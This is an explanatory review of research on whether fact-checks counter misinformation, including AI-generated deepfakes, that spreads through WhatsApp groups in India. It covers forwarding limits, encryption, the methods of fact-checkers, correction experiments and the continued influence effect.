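# Does fact-checking work against AI-generated misinformation on messaging apps? The evidence from India

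## How false content and fact-checks travel on WhatsApp in India

Fact-checkers investigate a specific claim, image, audio clip or video and publish a judgement on whether it is true, with the evidence. In India, much of the false content they investigate spreads through WhatsApp, a messaging app owned by the American company Meta. Some of that content now comes from generative AI, software that produces images, speech and video on request. Generative AI makes it easy to create convincing fabrications, and private messaging hides them from everyone outside the chat, including Meta.

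Researchers disagree about how much fact-checks achieve under these conditions. Some say corrections reliably lower belief in false claims. Others argue that a falsehood still influences people's judgement after they have accepted the correction. A third group doubts that either finding matters much in private chats, where a fact-check may never reach the people who saw the falsehood, or may reach a group that does not want to hear it.

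### Who uses WhatsApp, and in what groups

India is WhatsApp's largest market, with more than 500 million users according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *WhatsApp faces major setback in India after latest warning* (2026). An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Indian startup head appointed as new WhatsApp boss* (2026), attributes that number to government figures from 2021. Estimates from 2024 range from around 400 million monthly users, in Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024), to over 535 million, in Sinha's *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy* (2024). In the survey used in Reuters Institute's *Alarm bells are ringing in my brain*, WhatsApp came close behind YouTube as a social platform for news, although the respondents were mainly English-speaking internet users and do not represent the country.

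Group chats matter most for the spread of false content, because one message there reaches every member at once. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) is the largest study of these chats. Surveyors visited villages in ten districts of Uttar Pradesh, a large northern state, and asked residents to donate data from their groups. About 3,500 people agreed, providing more than five million messages from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024. The median group had 104 members, and much of the discussion was about politics, religion, caste and region. Participants chose which groups to share, and the researchers excluded very small ones, so the data probably under-represent intimate family chats.

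Sinha describes family groups where "good morning" messages, jokes and entertaining clips are welcome but anything against the group's politics may not be. Administrators remove people who break these rules, and members police one another. People also think about which messages belong in which group, so they don't automatically forward a joke or rumour from one to the next.

Political parties get around this by building groups of their own. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) runs at least five million, according to an investigation by the news site Rest of World that Sinha summarises. They are organised at national, state, district and polling-booth level, with separate groups for farmers, young people, doctors, traders, women and particular castes. By the same account, the party can send information across the country within 12 minutes.

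Digital Witness Lab, a research group at Princeton University, studied 20 groups for that investigation in Mandi, a Himalayan town of about 26,000 people. Ten were openly political, all of them BJP groups. Five were what the lab called surrogate groups, which party workers ran or administered without using the party's name, and five were ordinary community groups. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened a contested Hindu temple in Ayodhya in January 2024, daily traffic in the political groups rose from an average of 124 messages to 234, and in the surrogate groups from 129 to 255. In the community groups it rose only from 62 to 72. A journalist assembled this sample by joining whatever groups she could find, and she found none from rival parties, so the figures describe one town and one party. Pulitzer Center found no mechanism in WhatsApp for marking a group as a campaign operation, so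 a member of a surrogate group may mistake party material for neighbourhood chat.

### What end-to-end encryption prevents

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. WhatsApp applies it to personal messages and calls by default, so the company cannot read the data its servers pass along.

On an open feed such as Facebook's or X's, by contrast, the company holds each post in readable form, and an algorithm decides who sees it. Once the company learns that a video is false, it can label it, rank it lower so that fewer people see it, or delete it, and it can do the same to every copy its software recognises. But the company may not use these powers. Sinha recounts that during India's 2024 general election, two campaigning organisations submitted 22 test advertisements to Meta, modelled on real hate speech and disinformation,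 and Meta's reviewers approved 14 of them.

WhatsApp has none of these powers over private messages. It cannot label a particular video as false, or find and remove copies, because it does not know which messages contain the video. It has no ranking to adjust, since chats show messages in chronological order, which also means that no algorithm pushes sensational falsehoods to the top. Liu and colleagues add that nobody, including WhatsApp, can trace a message's full path from group to group.

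WhatsApp can still police account behaviour and change the app's design. It told the Mozilla Foundation, in *WhatsApp Responds to Our Elections Questions*, that it bans over eight million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, which it detects from patterns of activity. In some countries it also shows a magnifying-glass button beside highly forwarded messages that lets recipients search the web for the claim. Its main tool against viral content is a restriction on forwarding.

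### The "forwarded many times" label and the forwarding limits

Each forwarded WhatsApp message carries a count of how many times it has been forwarded along that chain. Below five, the recipient sees the label "Forwarded". From five upwards, the label is "Forwarded many times", with a double arrow. WhatsApp can therefore mark a message as viral without knowing its content. The company told Mozilla Foundation that it had tested several styles of label and found that more complex wording could work less well, particularly among people with low literacy. It therefore uses a deliberately neutral label, which indicates that the message probably did not originate with a close contact but does not show whether the content is true.

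WhatsApp limited forwarding in stages, starting in India, where people forwarded more messages, photos and videos than anywhere else, according to the company's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In July 2018 it began testing a limit of five chats at a time for Indian users. It extended that limit worldwide in January 2019, replacing the previous maximum of 20. In April 2020 it restricted messages labelled "many times" to one chat at a time. Since May 2022, a message that has already been forwarded can go to only one group at a time.

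WhatsApp reports that total forwards fell by about 25% after the five-chat limit, and that highly forwarded messages fell by more than 70% after the 2020 rule. Both figures count messages of every kind, so they don't show how much of the decline was false content. The Mozilla Foundation objected that outsiders could not judge the limits without knowing how WhatsApp defines success.

There is less independent evidence. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, mapped public political groups in three countries, including 5,839 in India, and linked any two that shared a member. They then simulated a rumour with a model borrowed from epidemiology. One user posts the rumour to a limited number of groups, everyone in those groups is exposed, and each exposed person has some probability of passing it on. A limit of five chats slowed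 the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the 256 chats WhatsApp once allowed. A highly contagious rumour still eventually reached nearly everybody. With the five-chat limit and timings taken from real posts in the Indian groups, the simulated rumour reached 60% of users within 200 minutes.

The study may understate the effect of the present limits because it predates the stricter rules of 2020 and 2022. It may also overstate their effect because the model assumes that people obey them, and many do not. Anyone can reset the forwarding count by copying a text, or by saving a video and posting it again. Digital Witness Lab saw this happen in Mandi. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, examined about ten million messages in 1,101 Brazilian political groups and concluded that users could easily get around the restrictions. Of the duplicated content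 that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59% did not carry the flag.

In the Uttar Pradesh data, which all date from after the 2022 rule, about three-quarters of the messages with a recorded count were not forwards, and only 74,037, or roughly 1.5%, had a count of five or more. A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 highly forwarded items from late 2023 and classified 401 as misinformation. Most of the rest were advertisements, greetings, religious material, entertainment and ordinary news, so a user who treated the label as a sign of falsehood would usually be wrong. Liu and colleagues also estimated, from the times at which the same item appeared in different groups, that harmful messages (misinformation, hate speech and propaganda) travelled through longer chains of groups than other messages did and reached more groups at each step, although the limits may have slowed them.

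### Synthetic media, deepfakes, cheapfakes and AI slop

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated wholly or partly, whether or not they are meant to deceive. In the 2024 election, Indian campaigns used AI-generated voice calls to coordinate workers and canvass voters.

A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. A common type in India shows a prominent business figure recommending a fraudulent investment. The maker takes real footage, generates a new voice track, and alters the lips to match it.

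Cheapfakes can be made without AI, by cropping or editing real footage or giving it a false caption. In 2018 a child-safety film from Karachi, Pakistan, circulated in India without its ending, in which the actors playing the kidnappers return the boy and hold up a message to parents. Without that ending, the film looked like security footage of a real abduction. Similar kidnapping rumours on WhatsApp preceded a series of mob killings in which more than two dozen people died.

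AI slop is cheap, mass-produced AI content that people make to attract views and advertising money. It often contains no particular claim. The Indian YouTube channel Bandar Apna Dost had drawn around two billion views by late 2025 with AI-made clips of a lifelike monkey in human situations.

Organisations define "deepfake" and "cheapfake" differently. In *Year of elections*, Raina, head of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian body that examines suspected AI audio and video, reports that her unit saw fewer deepfakes during the 2024 campaign than real videos with a synthetic audio track. The unit classed many of these videos as cheapfakes because the pictures involved no generative AI. Under a stricter definition, which reserves "cheapfake" for media made without AI, these videos would count as synthetic, and as deepfakes where the voice imitates a real person. Counts of deepfakes from different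 organisations are therefore not always comparable.

### How fact-checkers work, and who they are

A fact-checking organisation finds claims by monitoring public posts, broadcasts and speeches, and through tiplines, which are messaging accounts where users forward suspicious content. It cannot check everything, so editors choose claims that evidence can settle and that are spreading or could do harm. A checker then looks for the earliest version of the item, often by running still frames from a video through an image search, and compares the place, date and speaker with the caption. The checker also consults official records and calls the people involved. After an editor reviews the draft, the organisation publishes an article with a verdict and the evidence behind it, often in several languages.

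Suspected AI material goes through extra checks. Staff at the Deepfakes Analysis Unit first review the audio or video a user has sent. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detection programs. When at least three programs indicate manipulation, the unit passes the file to outside forensic specialists. It then publishes a report on its website and sends it to the user. The unit judges only whether AI was involved and leaves its partners to assess whether the underlying claim is true. After the 2024 election, those partners were 12 media organisations working in several Indian languages.

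The unit belongs to the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an association of Indian fact-checkers and publishers. The better-known fact-checkers include the independent outlets Alt News, BOOM and Factly, as well as Vishvas News, which belongs to the Jagran newspaper group. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, also has a fact-checking desk. The central government's Press Information Bureau has issued verdicts on claims about the government since 2019. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have put platforms under legal pressure to remove anything a government unit marked as false.

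### From exposure to effect

A fact-check reduces the harm of a false item only if several things happen in order. Someone who saw the item reports it, or a checker comes across it. An organisation then checks it and publishes a verdict. The verdict has to reach people who saw the item, and they have to believe it. Believing it must then change what they think of the person or event concerned, or what they do next.

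Fact-checkers can find false posts on an open platform themselves, but in a private chat they depend on a member to send them the message. Banaji and Bhat, in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, held focus groups in four Indian states in 2019 and heard repeatedly that people judge a message by who forwarded it. Participants also said that respect for the sender often kept them from reporting a message they suspected.

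In the 2019 data of Melo and colleagues, about 80% of images disappeared from the groups within two days of first appearing. But some kept circulating, and in India and Brazil around 40% of shares came more than a day after an image's first share and around 20% more than a week after. A fact-check that takes three days therefore comes too late for most images but can still catch the ones that last.

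WhatsApp differs most from an open feed in how corrections (any messages telling people that something they saw is false) reach users. No one has a list of the people who received a false video, so no one can send them the correction. Fact-checkers can publish on their websites, answer the users who wrote to their tiplines, and post to WhatsApp Channels, the app's one-way broadcast feeds. Otherwise, they rely on peer corrections, in which an ordinary user, such as another member of the group, posts the fact-check or says that the item is false. WhatsApp's forwarding limits also apply to fact-checks, because the app cannot distinguish them from rumours.

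The share of believers a fact-check corrects is the share it reaches multiplied by the share of those it persuades. If 100,000 people believed a false video, and a fact-check reached 5,000 of them and persuaded half, 97,500 would still believe the video. An experiment in which everyone in the corrected group reads the fact-check would still find a large effect.

Studies of fact-checking measure different things, but four outcomes recur. The most common is belief. Researchers ask people how accurate they think a claim is and compare those who saw a correction with those who did not. Better studies also include true claims to measure discernment, or how well people tell true from false, because a message that made people doubt everything would also lower belief in false claims. A second outcome is attitude toward the person targeted. This is measured separately because a voter may accept that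 a clip of a politician is fake and still think less of the politician. A third is sharing, which can mean what people say they would forward or what they actually forward. The first is easy to ask in a survey, but the second is hard to observe because chats are encrypted. The fourth is reach, the proportion of people exposed to the false item who also receive the fact-check. Researchers have to estimate it from tipline records, donated messages and surveys because nobody can count exposures in private chats.

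## The view that corrections work

Ethan Porter of George Washington University and Thomas Wood of Ohio State University have run many of the experiments behind the view that fact-checks work. They argue that people who read a fact-check of a false claim usually end up with more accurate beliefs about it, whatever their country or politics. Fact-checkers often put it more bluntly. The British charity Full Fact titled its 2021 account of a study it helped to run *Fact checking works*.

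Porter and Wood (2024), who hold this view, write in their evidence review *Factual corrections* that corrections mostly change beliefs and have little or no influence on attitudes and behaviour. They also concede that people who see a falsehood are very unlikely to see the correction. Nearly all the studies that support this view measure belief. Some also ask about attitudes and a few ask what people would share, but none measures how many people a correction reaches.

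### The experiments in four countries

Most earlier research on fact-checking came from North America, Europe and Australia. To see whether the results held elsewhere, Porter and Wood ran the same kind of experiment at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Working with the fact-checking organisations Chequeado, Africa Check and Full Fact, they tested 22 fact-checks on subjects such as Covid-19, climate change and the economy. Two of these ran in all four countries, for a total of 28 experiments. According to the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, in *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*, these two dealt with the claim that salt water kills the coronavirus and the idea of "global cooling".

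For each claim, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The control group saw nothing about the claim, the second group saw the false claim, and the third saw the false claim followed by the fact-check. Everyone then rated how strongly they believed a statement based on the claim, on a five-point scale. Because assignment was random, any sizeable difference between the groups' averages must come from what they read.

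On average, the fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points, while seeing a false claim without a fact-check raised belief by less than 0.07 points. One fact-check therefore more than offset one exposure, leaving people more accurate than those who had not seen the claim in the study. Full Fact adds that people's accuracy improved regardless of their political affiliation, including on climate change and the pandemic. The charity had an interest in a good result, but it and its partners had decided beforehand to publish whatever they found.

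The experiments found that the false claims had a very small effect, but they are better evidence about what fact-checks do than about how much harm misinformation does. Participants saw each claim once, in a survey, and not from anyone they knew, whereas a WhatsApp rumour may come several times in a week, from an uncle and then from a neighbour. Some participants had probably also heard the claims before the study, so seeing them once more would have had less effect.

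Porter and Wood later joined three other political scientists to test the method during a real campaign. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people in the last two months of the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers chose 21 false items that were spreading at the time and showed participants the items and the fact-checks of them by the American organisation PolitiFact, both in nearly their original form. On average, the falsehoods had first appeared only 13 days before the study used them.

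The team scored belief from 0 to 100, combining how accurate people thought a claim was with how sure they were. The false items raised belief by an average of 4.3 points, and the fact-checks then lowered it by 10.5. The fact-check reduced belief by more than chance could plausibly explain in 20 of 24 comparisons and increased it in none.

When a fact-check contradicted a claim that flattered their own side, Democrats changed their beliefs more than Republicans did. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans had more often seen the falsehoods before, since those favourable to their party seemed to circulate more widely, and that beliefs are harder to shift after earlier exposure. If so, fact-checking an Indian rumour after it has been in family groups for a week should work somewhat less well than fact-checking it on the first day.

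Reducing belief in a false claim is different from improving discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested discernment in online experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who rated both true and false claims. Existing strategies for countering misinformation lowered belief in the false claims but also made people more doubtful of the true ones. Porter and Wood's figures show how people judged the claim being checked, so they should not be read as a measure of judgement in general.

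### Why the backfire effect did not hold up

For several years, many researchers feared that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservative Americans who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed, a result that became known as the backfire effect. The usual explanation was motivated reasoning, in which people whose identity is tied to a belief mentally argue against contrary evidence and end up surer than before. If the backfire effect were common, sending fact-checks to a partisan WhatsApp group would be a bad idea.

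Wood and Porter looked for the backfire effect in five trials covering 52 claims and 10,100 participants, and did not find it for any claim. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), a post on a science blog, lists more than a dozen studies with the same result, some of them on the topics where researchers had first reported backfire. The researchers who wrote the original paper took part in several of these studies.

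A second version of the worry is that a fact-check might spread a rumour to people who had never heard it, because it has to repeat the rumour to deny it and people tend to find familiar claims more believable. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found that belief in an unfamiliar claim averaged 4.39 among people who had read only a fact-check of it and 4.38 among people who had read nothing. Among people who had seen the claim first, belief averaged 4.81 without a fact-check and 3.86 with one. This is reassuring for anyone who broadcasts fact-checks on a WhatsApp Channel, where many followers will not have seen the original rumour.

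Porter and Wood describe backfire as exceedingly rare and suggest that study design may have produced it. If people answer a vague question partly at random, a small group's average belief in a false claim will sometimes rise by chance after a correction, and a researcher who examines enough groups and claims will eventually find such a case. Larger samples and better questions make these chance results less likely.

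Corrections quite often have no effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that a correction shown without the original falsehood clearly reduced people's reliance on the false information, as measured by rating scales, when scepticism about the correction was low, but made no detectable difference when scepticism was high. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, a study of Chinese university students, also found mixed results. On one false story, 41.4% of the students moved towards the truth after the fact-check, while 44.5% did not change their view. A fact-check can therefore improve beliefs on average while leaving many people's views unchanged.

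### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually expressed as d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.3, the average person in the corrected group is more accurate than about 62% of the uncorrected group.

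Estimates of how well corrections work vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 results from 6,878 people and found very large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33. *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 results from 20,963 people, covering only political claims, and found an effect of 0.29. Fact-checks were less effective when they used graded verdicts such as "half true" or refuted only part of a claim. Participants' existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also weakened the effects. More seriously, Walter and colleagues found that the effects became negligible as the experiments more closely resembled how people see fact-checks in real life.

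The sharpest dispute is about correcting science misinformation. In 2023 Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported, from 75 studies, that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this number mixed two comparisons. The correction effect compares people who saw a falsehood and its correction with people who saw only the falsehood. The persistence effect compares the corrected people with people who never saw the falsehood, and so measures how much influence the falsehood still has after correction.

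Chan and Albarracín had given the persistence figures a minus sign and averaged them with the correction figures. Suppose a false story raises average belief from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale and a correction lowers it to 50. The correction has removed 10 points and 10 remain, so the combined score is zero, even though the correction halved the increase in belief.

In *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the method. They argued that debunking a claim means defeating it, which a correction does not do if it leaves as much error as it removes. They also pointed out that only 28% of the experiments reported both effects. But they gave the correction effect separately, as 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.28 to 0.50. The two sides therefore agree on the narrower point that corrections reduce false belief.

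Their reply also contains a reason to think that 0.39 is too high. When they plotted the results by size and precision, correction studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing, perhaps because researchers left disappointing experiments unpublished. An effect of roughly 0.3, the figure for political fact-checks, is probably a safer expectation than anything above 1. A separate argument against relying on fact-checks is that some damage remains after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False and Misleading Information*, a review for the British government, accept this limit but say that debunking can still be effective. They say it works best when it is quick, explains why the claim is false and comes from a trusted source.

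### How long the effects last

Porter and Wood contacted participants again about two weeks after the first survey in three of their four countries. The fact-checks still had a detectable effect on 11 of 17 issues, and about 40% of the original gain remained. With a third researcher, Velez, they used the same three groups to test vaccine claims in ten countries in June and July 2021. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* reports that 39% of the effect remained after two weeks.

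The effect lasted somewhat better in the American election experiments, with 66% remaining after one week and 50% after more than two. The second figure is less certain because it rests on only six claims. Coppock and colleagues also acknowledge that the gains did not last in a similar study of Covid-19 claims in the United States and Britain, although that study tested fewer claims.

None of these studies can show whether the effect of a correction fades faster than the effect of the falsehood. Coppock and colleagues thought it unethical to leave participants misinformed, so at the end of the first survey they told the truth to those who had seen only the false items. That was the right decision, but it meant they could not track the effect of an uncorrected falsehood over time.

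How much it matters that the effect of corrections fades depends on the rumour. A false kidnapping alert on WhatsApp is dangerous for hours or days, so a correction that people remember for a week would outlast the danger. Claims about vaccines, or about what a religious minority is supposedly plotting, keep returning in slightly different forms. A single fact-check whose effect halves every two weeks is weak protection against these claims, and fact-checkers would have to repeat their corrections.

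### Whether changed beliefs change anything else

Attitudes moved far less than beliefs did. In the 2020 election study, participants rated the people and groups concerned on a scale from 0 to 100, and fact-checks moved those ratings by less than a quarter of a point. In an earlier experiment, which Coppock and colleagues summarise, correcting a false claim by Donald Trump made his supporters more accurate about the claim but did not noticeably change their opinion of him. In the ten-country study, corrections did not shift attitudes towards vaccines either.

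But the false items had equally tiny effects on feelings. A single falsehood about a famous politician may do little to change an opinion that voters have formed over years, which would leave little damage for a fact-check to undo. Coppock and colleagues cite two exceptions. In one study, false stories changed how people said they would vote. In another, viewers thought better of a candidate's debate performance after a fact-check confirmed what the candidate had said.

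A fairer test would look at an attitude that depends directly on the false claim. Attitudes to mob violence set off by rumours are an example, because the attackers justify the violence by accusing the victim of something the victim did not do.

### The test in Uttar Pradesh and Pakistani Punjab

Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024), in *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, studied this question in two places where such attacks have happened. From September to November 2022, interviewers visited 1,800 people at home in western Uttar Pradesh and 1,500 in Pakistan's Punjab province. The Indian sample included only Hindus, since the victims there are disproportionately Muslim. In Pakistan, where mobs have mostly attacked people accused of blasphemy, nearly all participants were Sunni Muslims, the country's majority.

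Each person listened through headphones to three short reports styled as radio or television bulletins. In every report, a rumour spread on social media and a mob then attacked the person accused. The Indian rumours were that a Muslim man had abducted a Hindu woman to convert her (a conspiracy theory known as "love jihad"), that a Muslim had transported cow meat, and that Muslims were deliberately spreading Covid-19. The Pakistani rumours were about blasphemous posts online, the burning of a Quran and the tearing down of religious posters.

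For each report, participants were randomly assigned to also hear a correction or not. In the correction to the abduction story, the newsreader said that journalists from several Hindi channels, including Aaj Tak, Zee News and NDTV, had spent a month interviewing police, eyewitnesses, neighbours and local leaders. They had found that the couple married for love and that the mob acted on false information. Some versions of the reports also described what the police did, or included a real message from a national leader against mob violence.

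After each report, the interviewers asked how accurate the rumour was, how strongly the participant supported the attackers, how strongly the neighbours would support them, and whether the mob deserved punishment. Belief in every rumour fell among people who had heard the correction. Support for the attackers also fell, by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan. More people wanted the mob punished, though that change was smaller.

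These changes are modest, but the starting point was difficult. Most of the uncorrected Indian participants believed each of the rumours, and people in both countries openly told the interviewers that they distrusted the religious minority. Badrinathan and colleagues had expected corrections to work less well on the most distrustful participants, but found no such difference. This is probably the best evidence that Porter and Wood's general result applies to the region, since the rumours were local, the prejudice was strong and the interviews took place in people's own homes.

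The cow-meat rumour was the exception. The correction also reduced belief in this rumour, but it did not reduce support for the attackers, which was already higher than for the other two Indian rumours. A real message from Prime Minister Modi condemning violence in the name of cow worship had no effect either, although more than half of the sample gave him the highest rating. Badrinathan and colleagues suspect that people doubted he meant it, given his party's Hindu nationalist politics. In Pakistan, a comparable message from the former prime minister Imran Khan did lower support for the attackers.

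Badrinathan and colleagues suggest that cow protection is more prominent and more closely tied to party politics than the other issues. Laws protecting cows go back to 1955 and have broad support. A person who approves of attacking suspected cow smugglers to defend the community's values can learn that a particular suspect was innocent and still approve of such attacks. Correcting beliefs may therefore achieve the least for the rumours that fact-checkers in India most want to defuse.

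The experiment also gave corrections favourable conditions. Badrinathan and colleagues deliberately wrote a strong correction, backed by several news organisations and much more detailed than a typical one-line fact-check. They asked their questions immediately afterwards, so they could not say whether the change lasted a day. They asked about the attack in the report, not about mob violence in general. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted, although the researchers argue against this because people freely admitted to intolerant views, and those hearing a correction for the second time responded much like those who had not heard one before.

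### Whether people would have read the fact-check

In all of these experiments the researchers chose who would see the correction, and participants had little reason to skip it. Outside a study, people have to come across a fact-check and then decide to spend time on it. American data suggest that few do. PolitiFact shared its web traffic with Coppock and colleagues, who picked fact-checks that were already popular. Over eight weeks, those correcting claims favourable to Republicans averaged 138,971 views and those correcting claims favourable to Democrats averaged 45,123, compared with the more than 150 million Americans who voted in that election.

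Attention matters even after someone opens a fact-check. Coppock and colleagues found that fact-checks worked better for some people than others, depending on traits such as personality and thinking style, and their exploratory analysis suggests that this may reflect how long people spent reading. Someone glancing at a forwarded link in a busy group chat would presumably gain less than a survey participant. The headphones in Uttar Pradesh may have made people listen more closely than they would to a bulletin playing in the next room.

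On open platforms, a correction can be attached to the false post itself, so readers don't have to look for it. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites research in which warning labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and people's stated intention to share them by 24.7%, including among those who distrust fact-checkers. Maldita.es also found that fact-checkers' articles were the third most cited source in Community Notes, the explanations that X users write beneath misleading posts. Encryption rules out both methods in WhatsApp chats.

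## The view that corrected falsehoods keep their influence

A correction can lower belief in a false claim, but people who understand the correction and can repeat it still use the false information when they reason about what happened. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known experiment on it in 1994. Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker have since led much of the research, and they wrote a widely cited review with Seifert and others, *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2012). One of its examples is a 1998 study that suggested a link between a common childhood vaccine and autism. British health authorities immediately pointed to the lack of evidence, but the study still caused widespread fear.

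Most of the evidence for this view is about how people reason about an event, and some is about their attitudes to a person or institution. It does not cover what people forward or how many people a correction reaches.

### The warehouse fire

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran Johnson and Seifert's experiment online with the original story. Seventy-eight Americans read 15 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Each message appeared alone for at least ten seconds, and participants could not go back.

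The first five messages reported the fire and gave general details. The sixth suggested a cause by implying that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. In message 13, two of the three groups learned from a police investigator that there had been no paint or cylinders. One of these groups then read in message 14 that the fire was arson. The third group never saw a correction, and its message 13 said that the injured firefighters had left hospital.

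Participants then answered six inference questions, such as what could have caused the fumes or why the fire spread so quickly. They typed the answers in their own words, because a list of options might have reminded them of the paint. Two coders gave a point for each answer that clearly blamed the paint or the cylinders, such as "gas cylinder explosion", but not for an answer about envelopes and bales of paper. Other questions tested whether participants remembered facts from the story and what the investigator had said.

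Both corrected groups blamed the paint and cylinders less often than the uncorrected group did, and all three groups remembered the plain facts about equally well, so the correction worked. But this version of the experiment had no group that never read about the paint, which researchers need to measure how much influence the falsehood still had. Connor Desai and Reimers report that in studies with such a group, corrected people usually mention the falsehood more often than people who never saw it. Corrected people mention it less often than uncorrected people do, or in some studies just as often.

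Suppose, using invented numbers, that the uncorrected group blames the paint in an average of 4 of its 6 answers, the corrected group in 2, and the group that never read about paint in 0.5, since a few people will guess at chemicals unprompted. The falsehood added 3.5 answers blaming the paint, and the correction removed 2 of them. The corrected group blames the paint half as often as the uncorrected group, but still four times as often as the group that never read about it.

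The remaining influence is often much smaller than that. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, had 300 Americans read 27 statements about a fictitious man, John, including one that said he had kicked his dog hard in the head. The researchers then scored how much people's later answers relied on that claim, from 0 to 7. Compared with people who never saw the claim, those who saw it without a retraction scored 4.22 points higher and those who saw it with a retraction scored 0.49 points higher, so the retraction removed 88% of the effect.

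### Why the falsehood survives

One explanation, which goes back to Johnson and Seifert, is that people build a mental model of an event as they read about it. In the warehouse story, the paint explains the fumes, the explosions and the speed of the fire. A correction that only removes the paint from the story leaves all three without a cause. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, such gaps are uncomfortable, so people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one.

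If this is right, a bare denial should do little and a correction that supplies another cause should do much better. Several earlier experiments found this, including some that used arson to explain the warehouse fire. The 2018 replication found no clear advantage for people who also read about arson over those who read only the denial, but the two groups had 25 and 21 members, too few to detect a modest difference.

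A rival explanation is that people store the correction in memory but fail to recall it when they need it. The false claim feels familiar and comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. If so, corrections should lose force over time, and repeating the falsehood in a correction may be risky because repetition makes it more familiar.

Evidence on how the effects of falsehoods and corrections change over time gives this view some support. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, each participant went through all four combinations of seeing or not seeing a falsehood and seeing or not seeing a correction. Some answered immediately and others after a delay. With other influences set aside, the falsehood accounted for about 43% of the variation in immediate answers and 15% in delayed ones. The correction's share fell further,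 from 49% to 7%.

The prediction about repetition has found little support. A third explanation predicts the opposite, that restating the falsehood in a correction should help. It holds that readers have to bring the old and new information to mind together, notice that they conflict, and then revise their understanding. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory of this kind, in which new information becomes connected with what is already in memory when both are active at once. People with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and use several pieces of information at once, should also be less susceptible to the continued influence of a corrected falsehood.

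Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* by tracking the eye movements of 74 Australian students as they read 12 pairs of short news passages. The first passage in each pair gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a bushfire. The second passage had three versions. One did not mention the cause. Another said that lightning had started the fire, without mentioning the earlier report. The third reminded readers of the arson report, said that the authorities had ruled it out, and then gave lightning as the cause.

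Afterwards the students rated statements that depended on the original cause, such as whether the government should spend more on preventing arson. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the original cause averaged 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with a correction and 0.49 with a correction and a reminder. The reminder also helped the students remember that the story had changed. They mentioned the change 53% of the time with a reminder and 32% without one.

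The eye movements suggest how this happened. Students spent longer on passages that contained a correction and less time on the background details around it. They read faster when the passage included a reminder. Wong and colleagues conclude that stating the old claim beside the new one makes it easier to update the story.

Working memory, however, did not predict who kept relying on the original cause, and Wong and colleagues count this against the idea that people fail to integrate the correction. That seems too strong, because their two working-memory tests had reliability scores of 0.31 and 0.35, where 1 is perfectly consistent, and tests that noisy could easily miss a real relationship. The study also had no group that never read the original cause, so a score of 0.49 does not show how much influence survived. Some people would favour spending on arson prevention whatever they had read.

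Another possibility is that readers are behaving reasonably. Someone who reads first that there was paint in the closet and then that there was none may not know which report to trust, and so may give some weight to both. If so, explaining how the mistake arose should make the correction more convincing. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested this with 365 Americans, presenting the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some corrections said that the original report was an honest error, others that it was a deliberate lie, and others only that it was false. All three reduced reliance on the falsehood, with no detectable difference between them.

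This result also fits poorly with the other explanations, since they all imply that a more noticeable correction should work better. In a second experiment, which added a new story about a van crash, the continued influence effect was much weaker. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the story, which none of the explanations accounts for well.

### How much influence remains on average

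Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of a falsehood, but the average remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.1), only just distinguishable from zero. At that size, the average corrected person relied on the falsehood more than did about 54% of people who had never seen it, where 50% would mean no remaining influence.

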